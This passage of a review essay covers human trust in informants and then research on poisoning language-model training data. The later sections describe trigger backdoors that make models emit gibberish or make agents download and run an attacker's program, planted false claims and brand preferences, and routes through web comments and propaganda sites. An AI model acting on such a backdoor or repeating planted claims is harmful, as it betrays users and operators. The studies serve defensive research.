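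Children give less weight to the number of informants when the evidence is clearer. Bernard et al. (2015) found in *Children weigh the number of informants and perceptual uncertainty when identifying objects* that the number of people making a claim did not affect children's answers when the object was unambiguous. Older children were more resistant to testimony that contradicted their own perception.

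Implausible claims can also make children trust the informant less, as they do in the Bayesian models. *Selective Trust in Preschoolers* describes a study by Lane and Harris (2015) in which even 3-year-olds preferred an informant who seemed to be an expert. With age, children gave more weight to how intuitive the claim was. They became less trusting of an informant who said, for example, that a small object called a pleak would float if someone put it on a table.

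This protects children from nonsense, but it also makes it harder to teach them something true that sounds wrong. The adult's warning in Jaswal's experiment is one way around the problem, because it gives the child a reason to think the speaker has noticed the conflict and still stands by the claim.

### How far does trust extend?

A plumber may be very good at fixing toilets but have poor political judgement, as Sobel and Corriveau (2010) point out. Young children can make some distinctions between kinds of expertise. In an experiment by Kushnir, Vredenburgh and Schneider (2013), one informant knew the names of new toys but not how they worked, and another had worked out how to operate them but didn't know their names. Children preferred the first for learning names and the second for making toys work.

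Young children sometimes treat knowledge of one kind as a sign of another. Koenig and Harris found that children who had seen someone name objects correctly also trusted that person more about what new objects were for. This is reasonable, since an adult who knows what a thing is called usually knows its use. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) note that young children also expect nice people to be knowledgeable and knowledgeable people to be nice, though they have less reason to.

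### Liars and people who claim to know

Young children may believe what someone says even when they know that person deceives. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, Jaswal, Croft and colleagues (2010) hid a sticker and misled 3-year-olds about where it was. Some children heard an experimenter name the wrong place, and others saw her put an arrow on it. All of them searched in the wrong place at first. The children who saw the arrow soon learned to look in the opposite location, but those who heard the false statement kept believing it. Three-year-olds can therefore learn to reverse a misleading signal, but they seem to have difficulty doing so when the signal is speech.

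Children start to consider an informant's motives at about the same age. According to *Selective Trust in Preschoolers*, Mascaro and Sperber (2009) found that even 3-year-olds were less inclined to trust an informant who meant harm, and that the pattern was clearer from age 4. But the review also describes an experiment by Vanderbilt, Heyman and Liu (2018) in which 3- and 4-year-olds trusted ignorant informants less than ones who clearly intended to deceive. Trusting the deceiver more is a mistake when a sticker must be in one of two cups, because an ignorant informant can only guess, while a deceiver will point to the empty cup.

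Someone who says "I'm only guessing" is easier to deal with than a liar, because the listener can tell how much weight to give the claim. Psychologists call an informant well calibrated if their confidence matches what they know. A calibrated informant is vigilant about their own beliefs, and a listener can learn from the informant's doubts as well as their answers.

Gelpí and colleagues tested whether people use this. An informant said which of two blocks would make a machine play music, adding either that she knew or that she was guessing. The participant then saw evidence that the other block worked better. In the clearest version, the block she chose failed all six times and the other worked every time. The informant later returned and said she knew which of two new blocks would work.

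The informant had been wrong in both cases, but she had misjudged her own knowledge only when she said "I know". After the clear evidence, adults' odds of following her new recommendation were about a third as high if she had earlier claimed to know as if she had admitted guessing. Gelpí and colleagues compared these choices with a model that tracks both how much an informant generally knows and how well she knows the limits of her knowledge. Versions without either part fitted the adults' choices much worse.

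Four-year-olds behaved more like a model that tracks speakers' accuracy but assumes they know whatever they claim to know, and 3-year-olds showed only limited signs of tracking accuracy. Other research on preschoolers gives mixed results. Kushnir and Koenig (2017) found that 4-year-olds accepted information from someone who had earlier admitted ignorance but not from someone who had been confidently wrong. Several other studies found no sign that children between ages 3 and 6 use calibration, or how well a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy.

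A clearer preference for cautious informants seems to come later. Gelpí and colleagues cite evidence that children aged about 7 and over regard people who admit the limits of their knowledge as better sources than overconfident people. Children aged 5 and 6 would still defer to someone who claimed to know an unknowable fact, such as the number of leaves on all the trees in the world. But younger children can become more careful in another way. In an experiment by Orticio and colleagues (2024), 4- to 7-year-olds who had encountered false statements they could detect checked more before accepting a new claim.

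### Reasoning about knowledge, or something simpler?

The preference for accurate informants might come from reasoning about what each person knows. It might also come from association, if a child links one face with wrong-sounding words and likes the other face better. Or the child may be avoiding someone who behaves strangely, since adults hardly ever call a brush a plate.

Avoidance of strange behaviour cannot explain the whole pattern. In Koenig and Harris's experiments, 3-year-olds avoided an adult who admitted not knowing the names of things, which is not strange behaviour, but did not reliably avoid one who misnamed everything. In the sticker game, the informant's false claim sounded as ordinary as her true ones until the child saw the cups. *Selective Trust in Preschoolers* describes an experiment by Scofield and colleagues (2013) in which 3- and 4-year-olds preferred someone who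 succeeded by doing odd things, such as lifting a lid with their elbows, to someone who behaved normally and always failed.

Diesendruck, Carmel and Markson tested how children interpret a speaker after she makes mistakes in *Children's sensitivity to the conventionality of sources*. The speaker asked the child for an object by an unfamiliar name. If she knows the usual words, she probably means an unfamiliar object, because she would have asked for a familiar one by its ordinary name. Children were more likely to choose the unfamiliar object after she had named things correctly than after she had named them wrongly. This suggests that they had drawn a conclusion about her knowledge of words, since disliking an odd speaker wouldn't help them work out which object she wanted.

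Association is harder to rule out, because even infants can learn associations. It could explain why children trust attractive people and expect nice people to be clever. Sobel and Finiasz think it may also explain why very young children already tend to accept the better informant's words, while the ability to choose whom to ask improves with age. It does not explain as well Kushnir and colleagues' finding with toys, where the preferred person changed with the question, or cases in which someone's situation matters more than their record. For example, five-year-olds who want to know what is in a box will choose an informant who has looked inside but was often wrong before over one who was accurate before but has not looked.

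Nurmsoo, Robinson and Butterfill (2010), in *Children's Selective Learning from Others*, take children's sensitivity to what speakers know and believe as a sign of reasonable scepticism. If selective trust depends on understanding other minds, children who understand them better should also choose informants better. Pasquini and colleagues tested this with a crayon box that held birthday candles. Children who understand false beliefs will say that a friend who has not looked inside would expect crayons. Once the researchers allowed for age, success on this task didn't predict selective trust. The 18 children who got every false-belief question wrong still averaged 19.7 out of 30 on the trust questions, compared with 15 for guessing.

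Later studies did find a connection. Lucas and colleagues (2013) found one among children in Turkey, China and England. Brosseau-Liard, Penney and Poulin-Dubois (2015) found that children's understanding of other minds predicted whether they chose an accurate informant over an inaccurate one, but not whether they chose a strong person over a weak one to lift a box. This is better evidence than a simple correlation, because general cleverness should have helped with both choices.

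Another proposal is that young children recognise bad testimony but cannot stop themselves from acting on it. Jaswal and colleagues found in 2014 that children's tendency to believe false statements over first-hand experience was related to inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response. This would fit the 3-year-olds who kept believing the experimenter about the sticker. However, Lucas and colleagues found no link between selective trust and executive function, the broader set of abilities that includes inhibitory control. Sobel and Finiasz add that inhibitory control improves greatly in early childhood, but in their data children's acceptance of the better informant's words hardly changes with age.

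Hermes and colleagues suggest that children use both simple shortcuts and more sophisticated reasoning. *Children's Selective Trust in the Perspectives of Dual-Process Model* takes a similar view and names several shortcuts, including trusting people in general and trusting whoever seems better overall. Slower reasoning takes over when the shortcuts fail. This account fits the mixed results better than association or reasoning alone, but it could explain almost any result unless researchers specify in advance when a child will stop using a shortcut. Children's preference for someone who looked but has a bad record over someone who didn't look but has a good one is useful evidence here, because an overall impression of who is better would favor the wrong person.

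### Which findings hold up, and for whom?

The basic preference for accurate informants is well replicated. Sobel and Finiasz found no relation between a study's results and its publication year or the number of children tested. If small studies had been published mainly because they found large effects by chance, they should have shown stronger results than large studies. This is only partly reassuring, because all 63 papers were published and failed experiments may never have been.

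Results for 2-year-olds are less consistent. In several studies, they learned more words from accurate informants, but Krogh-Jespersen and Echols (2012) found that they learned equally well from accurate, inaccurate and ignorant ones. The effect of repetition is also uncertain. Haun and colleagues (2012) found that children copied an action more when one person repeated it, but Kim and Spelke's 4-year-olds were no more likely to believe a statement when it was repeated. The demonstrators in Haun and colleagues' experiment received food each time they performed the action, so the children may have been responding to the rewards.

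Most of the evidence comes from a narrow group of children. Of the 45 studies in *Selective Trust in Preschoolers*, 27 came from the United States. Among the 33 that reported ethnicity and social background, 88% had mostly white samples and 76% mostly middle-class ones. Only three of the 45 compared countries.

Existing comparisons suggest that at least some of the pattern extends further. Chen, Corriveau and Harris (2013) found that both European American and Taiwanese children aged 4 to 6 followed a majority, even when its members were of a different race from the child. But when only one member of a different-race majority remained with the dissenter, the children no longer preferred that member to the dissenter. Lucas and colleagues chose Turkish children partly because Turkish grammar marks whether a speaker saw something, heard it from someone else or worked it out. Turkish-speaking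 children therefore hear information about sources in ordinary conversation that English-speaking children would often have to ask for.

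## How well do adults filter what they are told?

Adults have had years of practice at judging informants. Psychologists still disagree about whether adults routinely check what they hear, or believe it first and check it only if something prompts them to.

### Vigilance or automatic belief?

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, take the first view. They use "epistemic vigilance" to mean the mental checks by which people guard against misinformation, and they think it evolved together with human communication. A false statement may produce the effect a speaker wants as well as a true one, but the listener usually benefits only if the statement is true. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them until listening no longer benefited them. People do listen to one another all the time, so Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners adjust their trust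 well enough to benefit on average.

Some of these checks concern the source, namely whether the speaker knows about the topic and wants to share what she knows. Others concern the content, such as whether a claim fits the listener's existing beliefs. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking through a crowd. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also watch for anyone absent-minded or aggressive, mostly without realizing it.

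Hugo Mercier, one of the co-authors, has since defended this view against the idea that people are gullible. *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) argues that people tend to reject messages that clash with their prior beliefs. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that mass persuasion almost never changes public opinion much, and that people are too hard to influence, not too easy.

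In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) defend the opposite view, which they trace to the philosopher Baruch Spinoza. They propose that understanding a statement already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a second step. They compare this to a library that labels only its fiction, where a new novel looks like nonfiction until someone labels it. René Descartes's view, as they read him, is like a library that labels both kinds, where a book without a label is one that nobody has assessed. The two systems produce different results only if something interrupts the labelling.

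### Experiments with distraction

Gilbert and colleagues had 35 students read statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", which supposedly defined words from Hopi, a Native American language, but actually used made-up words. After most statements, the screen showed "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone interrupted the students three-quarters of a second later, and they had to press a button. In a later test, students correctly identified 55% of the false statements when they had not been interrupted, but only 35% when they had. Interruption made little difference for true statements, which they correctly identified 55% of the time without it and 58% with it. This is the pattern we would expect if people accept statements as true by default and mark only the false ones.

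The estimate is rough, because each student saw only two false statements with an interruption. Sperber and colleagues also object that the statements were irrelevant to the students. Nothing follows from learning that a twyrin isn't a doctor, so the students had little reason to try to remember it. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) repeated the experiment with descriptions of people. They found Gilbert's pattern for claims that are uninformative if false, such as "this person walks barefoot to work", but not for a claim such as "this person is liberal", which, if false, suggests that the person is conservative.

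Prior beliefs also affect which claims adults accept. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) studied this using claims about the real world in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*. People mistook false claims for true more often than they mistook true claims for false when the claims were plausible, and the reverse held when the claims were implausible.

Guessing may explain some of the original result, since a person who has forgotten whether a statement was true might reasonably guess that it was. Gilbert and colleagues anticipated this objection and pointed out that their students were more likely to call an unfamiliar statement false than true. But Street and Kingstone (2016) found that distraction increased "true" answers only when people had to choose between "true" and "false", not when they could also answer "unsure".

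*More evidence against the Spinozan model* (Nadarevic and Erdfelder, 2019) used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. With trivia statements, distraction impaired memory for both "true" and "false" feedback. With the Hopi statements, it impaired memory only for "true" feedback, the reverse of what Gilbert's theory predicts. Nadarevic and Erdfelder concluded that people can store either label, depending on the context.

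Stronger evidence for automatic belief comes from experiments that measure what people do with false information. In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert and two colleagues had participants read crime reports in which red text marked the false statements. Some participants were distracted by also having to watch for a particular digit. According to the online essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, distracted readers recommended an average of 5.83 years in prison when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when they made it seem worse. For undistracted readers, the averages were 6.03 and 7.03 years. *Belief*, a recent philosophical defence of Gilbert's side, stresses that people later use information accepted under distraction as a premise in their reasoning, as they do with other beliefs.

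*The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) adapted this experiment for 74 students in Brussels. One voice read the true statements and another read the false ones, and the students knew in advance which voice was which. The false statements still affected how harshly they judged the criminals. The difference between the two versions was 0.48 standard deviations for distracted students and 0.57 for the others. Vigilance theorists have to explain why the students used information from a voice they knew to be unreliable. The result is also a problem for Gilbert's theory, which predicts that the undistracted students would have been able to reject the false statements.

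Other evidence also suggests that people check content automatically. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, describes research in which readers slowed down at claims that contradicted their knowledge, even when their instructions were to ignore the contradiction. Kubsch distinguishes this automatic check from the inclination to act on it, which a fluent and confident style can weaken. The experiments as a whole fit this distinction better than the idea that people at first believe everything they are told. People often notice when a claim conflicts with what they know, but they can't do this on unfamiliar subjects, and knowing that a statement is false doesn't stop it from influencing them.

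### Judging news and news outlets

Adults do fairly well when researchers ask them directly whether news is accurate. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled results from 67 research articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They were also somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (d = 0.32), so they erred towards scepticism.

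That scepticism was marked when a headline didn't suit people's political side, but there was no clear bias towards doubt when it did. Showing a headline's source made no clear difference to how well people told true from false, but this comparison was between separate studies, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect.

As a group, people are fairly good at judging which news outlets to trust. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019), Pennycook and Rand asked almost 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites, including mainstream outlets, highly partisan sites, and sites that published outright fabrications. With Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. Pfänder and Altay cite similar agreement in Europe.

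The crowd became much less accurate when Pennycook and Rand excluded ratings from people who had never heard of the site. People tend to distrust unfamiliar outlets, which helps because most fabricated news comes from obscure sites. They would also rate a careful new publication poorly for the same reason.

### Repetition

A claim feels truer to people who have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked students to rate 60 plausible but obscure statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared every time. Students grew more confident in the repeated statements, whether true or false, while their ratings of the others did not change.

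In a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues, people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.53). The evidence has since grown to 182 studies with 31,184 participants, according to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), which raised the concern that publication bias had affected earlier results. A higher truth rating also doesn't prove that someone believes a statement enough to act on it.

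The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) found that repetition raised truth ratings even for statements that contradicted what participants knew. Researchers had previously assumed that the effect would disappear when people knew the right answer.

*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* defends people's tendency to believe statements more when they are repeated. In its formal model, this tendency makes beliefs more accurate as long as the source usually tells the truth. Advertising and propaganda don't meet that condition, and the speaker decides how often to repeat a claim.

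People filter claims better when they pay attention to accuracy. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found no effect of repetition on belief when people concentrated on whether advertising claims were accurate. Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, found that warnings reduced the credibility that statements gained from repetition. The experiments on news always ask about accuracy, so their good results may overstate how well people filter what they read casually.

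### Corrections

A false claim can keep affecting people's reasoning after they have accepted a correction. This is called the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert, participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that it had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire.

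On average, misinformation still influences people slightly after it has been corrected. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining influence equivalent to a correlation of 0.05. Corrections worked less well when the false claim had come from a credible source or when people had heard it several times.

### Losing track of the source

People sometimes remember a claim but forget who made it. The news site The Debrief gives the example of "Hello, Clarice", a line that people wrongly attribute to Hannibal Lecter in *The Silence of the Lambs*. Jim Carrey says it in another film while imitating Lecter.

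In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave students articles on subjects such as nuclear-powered submarines. They attributed each article to a trustworthy source, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, for some students and to an untrustworthy one, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, for others. Immediately afterwards, a net 23% had moved towards the article's position when they trusted the source, compared with 7% when they did not. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, because the trusted sources had lost influence and the distrusted ones had gained it, a gain called the sleeper effect.

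Many of the students could still name the sources when asked, but they had stopped connecting them with their opinions. When Kelman and Hovland (1953) reminded people three weeks after a talk who had given it, the speaker's credibility again affected their opinions.

*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), a meta-analysis, found the sleeper effect mainly when both the message and the reason for distrusting it had made a strong impression at first. The effect was also stronger when people learned of the reason after the message.

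An earlier experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013) suggests why it helps to know beforehand how reliable a source is. Three men called Hans, Fritz and Paul presented trivia statements. One group knew in advance that Hans was always right, Paul was always wrong and Fritz was right half the time. This group later remembered better which statements came from Hans and Paul than people who knew only the names. Nadarevic and Erdfelder concluded that the group had stored each statement as true or false, instead of relying on memory for the name.

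### Copied reports and advice

Adults often fail to discount reports that share one origin. Yousif, Aboody and Keil tested this in *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019) with news articles that mostly agreed about a question such as the future of Japan's economy. The agreeing articles cited different primary sources for some participants and the same one for others. Both groups were equally confident in the majority's conclusion, even when participants had just said that independent sources would be more convincing.

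A later study suggests that people can do better. Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) found that participants gave more weight to a true consensus when the experiment made clear that the primary sources were independent. Some participants in the original study may have suspected that different experts had used the same data. But readers of ordinary news are rarely told whether the primary sources are independent.

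People are more cautious with a single adviser. In a typical experiment, they estimate a quantity, such as the year of a historical event, then see someone else's estimate and can revise their own. They usually move only 30 to 40% of the way towards the advice. If both estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, going halfway is best and cuts the average squared error by 50%. Moving 30% of the way cuts it by 42%, since 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Giving one adviser slightly too little weight therefore adds little error, but it adds more when several independent advisers agree. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

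### What is worth copying

A language model would benefit from comparing each new claim with existing knowledge, as people do, provided that it also considers how much the source knows about the subject and what the source has to gain. Pooled public ratings could be an easy way to get a first estimate of which outlets deserve trust, though they are a poor guide to unfamiliar outlets.

Copying the human response to repetition would be dangerous, because the web is full of duplicated text and a propagandist can easily add more. A model would also need to be better than most people at recognising when many reports share an origin. Excessive doubt about unwelcome news would do harm whenever the model's existing beliefs were wrong.

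The most serious human weakness for this purpose is that people remember a claim but forget its source. A reminder can often restore the connection in a person, but a trained model may keep a claim in its parameters without any record of who made it. If the model later learned that the source was unreliable, it could not tell which of its beliefs to revise. The source therefore has to influence what the model learns from the document during training, or the model has to store the source with the claim.

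## How much damage do junk and poisoned documents do?

Teaching a model to judge its sources is worthwhile only if unreliable documents harm models that can't judge them. Researchers usually measure that harm by adding bad text to the training data and comparing the resulting model with a similar one trained without it.

### Junk text

Xing and colleagues further pretrained four finished assistant models on Twitter posts, then briefly fine-tuned them. Some copies of each model were trained on junk and others on a control set of better posts. The researchers also trained copies of Llama 3 8B on mixtures of the two. When they defined junk as short, popular posts, the control posts were long ones that nobody had liked, shared or answered. The table shows how accurately Llama 3 8B answered difficult school science questions when told to reason step by step.

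| Share of junk | Junk means short, popular posts | Junk means superficial or attention-seeking posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 20% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| 80% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 67.7% |

Without any Twitter posts, the model scored 77.2%. Short, popular posts steadily reduced its accuracy, though even the control posts lowered it by 5 points. Superficial posts lowered accuracy only when the model received nothing else.

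After training on short, popular posts, the model gave no reasoning at all in 84% of its failures. It may have learned to be brief from the posts, but when the researchers separated the two features, popularity alone lowered accuracy by 16.6 points and short length alone by 10. Fine-tuning on ten times as many examples to repair the damage still left the model 17.3 points below its original accuracy.

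The junk these models received was concentrated at the end of training and came from one platform. Bad text scattered through pretraining seems to do less harm. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) found that 5% random noise raised the loss by only 0.2%, and that training did not collapse even at 20%. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that with enough computing power, no filtering worked best, and that large models even benefited from supposedly poor text. Its experiments concern cases where text is scarce relative to computing power, so discarding a mediocre page does more harm than it would if text were plentiful.

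Short posts have a pattern that a model could carry over into its answers, unlike random noise or the scattered errors in Krestnikov's mathematical problems. A small rise in average loss doesn't rule out more specific harm, such as junk crowding out facts that rarely appear in the training text.

### Why a fixed number matters

An attacker can choose a pattern and repeat it. Earlier research assumed the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. At 1,680 tokens per document, that would be about 155,000 documents for a dataset of 260 billion tokens, and about 13 million for the 22 trillion tokens behind the K2-Horizon models. If this assumption were correct, larger datasets would be harder to poison.

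Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

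The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the greater amount of clean text in their training data. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to the success of an attack that planted compliance with harmful requests.

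The figure of 250 may not hold for every kind of poison. A false claim about a familiar subject might need more documents because it has to compete with accurate documents, while a response to a meaningless phrase does not. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survived the training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

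### From a comment section to a training set

Poisoned documents do no harm unless they reach the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would do so, in three stages:

- They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and found them on 3.4%.
- They replaced existing comments with planted ones in saved copies of pages, without posting anything on real websites. A standard program for extracting a page's text kept 71.9% of them.
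- They applied the filters from an open training dataset called Dolma 3, and 5.5% of the remaining documents passed.

Multiplying the three gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so comment sections could in principle affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes. This comparison is rough because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and assumes that somebody tries to comment on every page, while the 0.067% is a share of a finished dataset. At this rate, someone would have to try to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting.

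The filters did little to single out planted comments. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, so most of the rejected pages probably failed for reasons unrelated to the planted comments. Rewriting documents with a language model, as some developers do, removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted opinions.

The estimate could be too high, because some websites have protections against automated posting that are not visible in a saved page. Other developers' filters may also be stricter or looser. Online advertisements also put outsiders' text on a page, but they were harmless here because the archived text never included their contents.

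### What remains after further training

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Models without planted text did this 51 to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to this rate, before and after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of helpful and safe answers). The percentages in the headings are shares of the training tokens.

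| Parameters | 0.001% planted, before | 0.001% planted, after | 0.1% planted, before | 0.1% planted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the higher dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift after instruction tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. At the lower dose, the initial shift grew with model size, but the larger models were also trained on more text, so the largest was trained on 20 times as much planted text as the smallest. That increase fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

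*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026, found the opposite trend with model size for a backdoor. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program the attacker chose. The trigger was either a rare string of characters or an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name.

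An attack counted as successful on a task if the behaviour appeared in at least one of the agent's 32 attempts. With the file path, this happened on 13.1% of tasks for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the rare string, the figures were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. These results are for the more effective of two kinds of poison. The other succeeded on only 3.2% of tasks with the largest model and the file path.

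The success rate on a single attempt would be lower, although an attacker may need only one success. The attack also used a large number of poisoned documents, roughly 500,000. With 2,500 documents, the largest model still ran the command on 1.4% of tasks containing the rare string, but this figure comes from a single training run. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never showed the behaviour, and they did about as well as clean agents on ordinary tests.

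Clean fine-tuning may have reduced the company preferences more than the triggered behavior because it includes many ordinary questions and answers but probably never includes the trigger. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

### False claims without a trigger

Poisoned documents can also plant false claims, which need no trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) simulated such an attack on the Pile, a popular training dataset. According to NYU Langone, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data (one token in every 100,000) with misinformation significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

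Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used false claims that people had made about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. People claimed on Facebook that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, only 24 of whom were charged over deliberately lit fires. They trained copies of a model on 100 passages from the misleading posts, on corrected versions or on unrelated text, and then asked each copy for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

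The models trained on the misleading posts claimed in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for models trained on unrelated text. Most of the questions did not mention arson. Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other 8.

In another experiment, passages that gave the correct number but called the cases "arrests for arson" produced the false claim in 58% of answers. Passages with the wrong number but accurate legal wording never produced it. The passages in the main experiment made up a large share of the further training text, nearly 2%, and all concerned one story.

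Asking a model directly about a false claim can also give a misleading picture of the damage. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France. In direct comparisons, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. A separate program then picked the capital from eight cities, using only the model's yes-or-no answers about groups of cities. It picked the false capital 2.7% to 21.3% of the time, depending on the model.

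Correcting the facts did not always repair the damage. In one experiment, training on the true capitals restored direct answers to at least 96.4% accuracy, but the program still chose the right city only 10.8% of the time, no better than chance. After the same correction, models that had never learned the false capitals reached 88.4%. Most of the errors were wrong cities other than the false capitals taught earlier, so the earlier training seems to have damaged the model's ability to use the facts even after it stopped preferring the false ones. Models recovered much better if the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them.

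### Propaganda in training and in web search

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites an estimate that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions.

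The report did not establish that the models had learned these claims in training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard statement it quotes refers to chatbots' "retrieved data", which usually means pages that a chatbot looks up while answering. A developer can block a website from those searches, but removing its influence from a trained model is much harder. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) argues that this would require fully retraining the model.

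Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found that chatbots repeated false claims far less often than NewsGuard had reported. They put 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda website, often while warning that the claim was unverified. They also criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation.

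Nearly all the citations came in reply to very specific questions that reputable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information and that deliberate manipulation contributed little. Both explanations could be true, since a propagandist could target those gaps. Citations are also better evidence of what a chatbot found in a search than of what it learned in training.

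DFRLab, a research group that studies disinformation, looked at training data more directly and found that Common Crawl held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. It could not test whether a model had learned from them, because the large model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data only up to December 2023. The model did reproduce an older article from the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word, though this doesn't prove that it treats the article's claims as true. It reproduced nothing from a website in another Russian campaign, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages, so a page's presence in the archive doesn't prove that a model trained on it.

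The strongest evidence that propaganda can influence a model through training comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in an open training dataset, or 1.64%, matched text from Chinese state-coordinated media. The researchers then further pretrained Llama 2 13B on such text. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. This text was presumably written for human readers, so it is not poison in the strict sense.

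Commercial models show a similar pattern. In 75.3% of comparisons, human judges found answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable in Chinese than in English. State media may not be the only cause, since Chinese and English training text differ in many other ways. Commercial models from 2023 and 2024 also completed distinctive phrases from state media 3 to 10% of the time. Messing, a co-author, later repeated this test and found that newer models completed the phrases at substantially higher rates.

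## Do models already learn more from reliable sources in ordinary training?

Small experiments suggest that ordinary training can make a model learn more from a reliable source, if the training text itself shows which source is right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. The training changes how much the model learns from later documents of a certain kind, without being designed to. The main evidence comes from experiments in 2023 and 2024 on models that are small or old by today's standards. A larger experiment in 2025 found that the credibility of the people and institutions in a document made no difference, but it tested credibility differently.

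### Random tags and famous people

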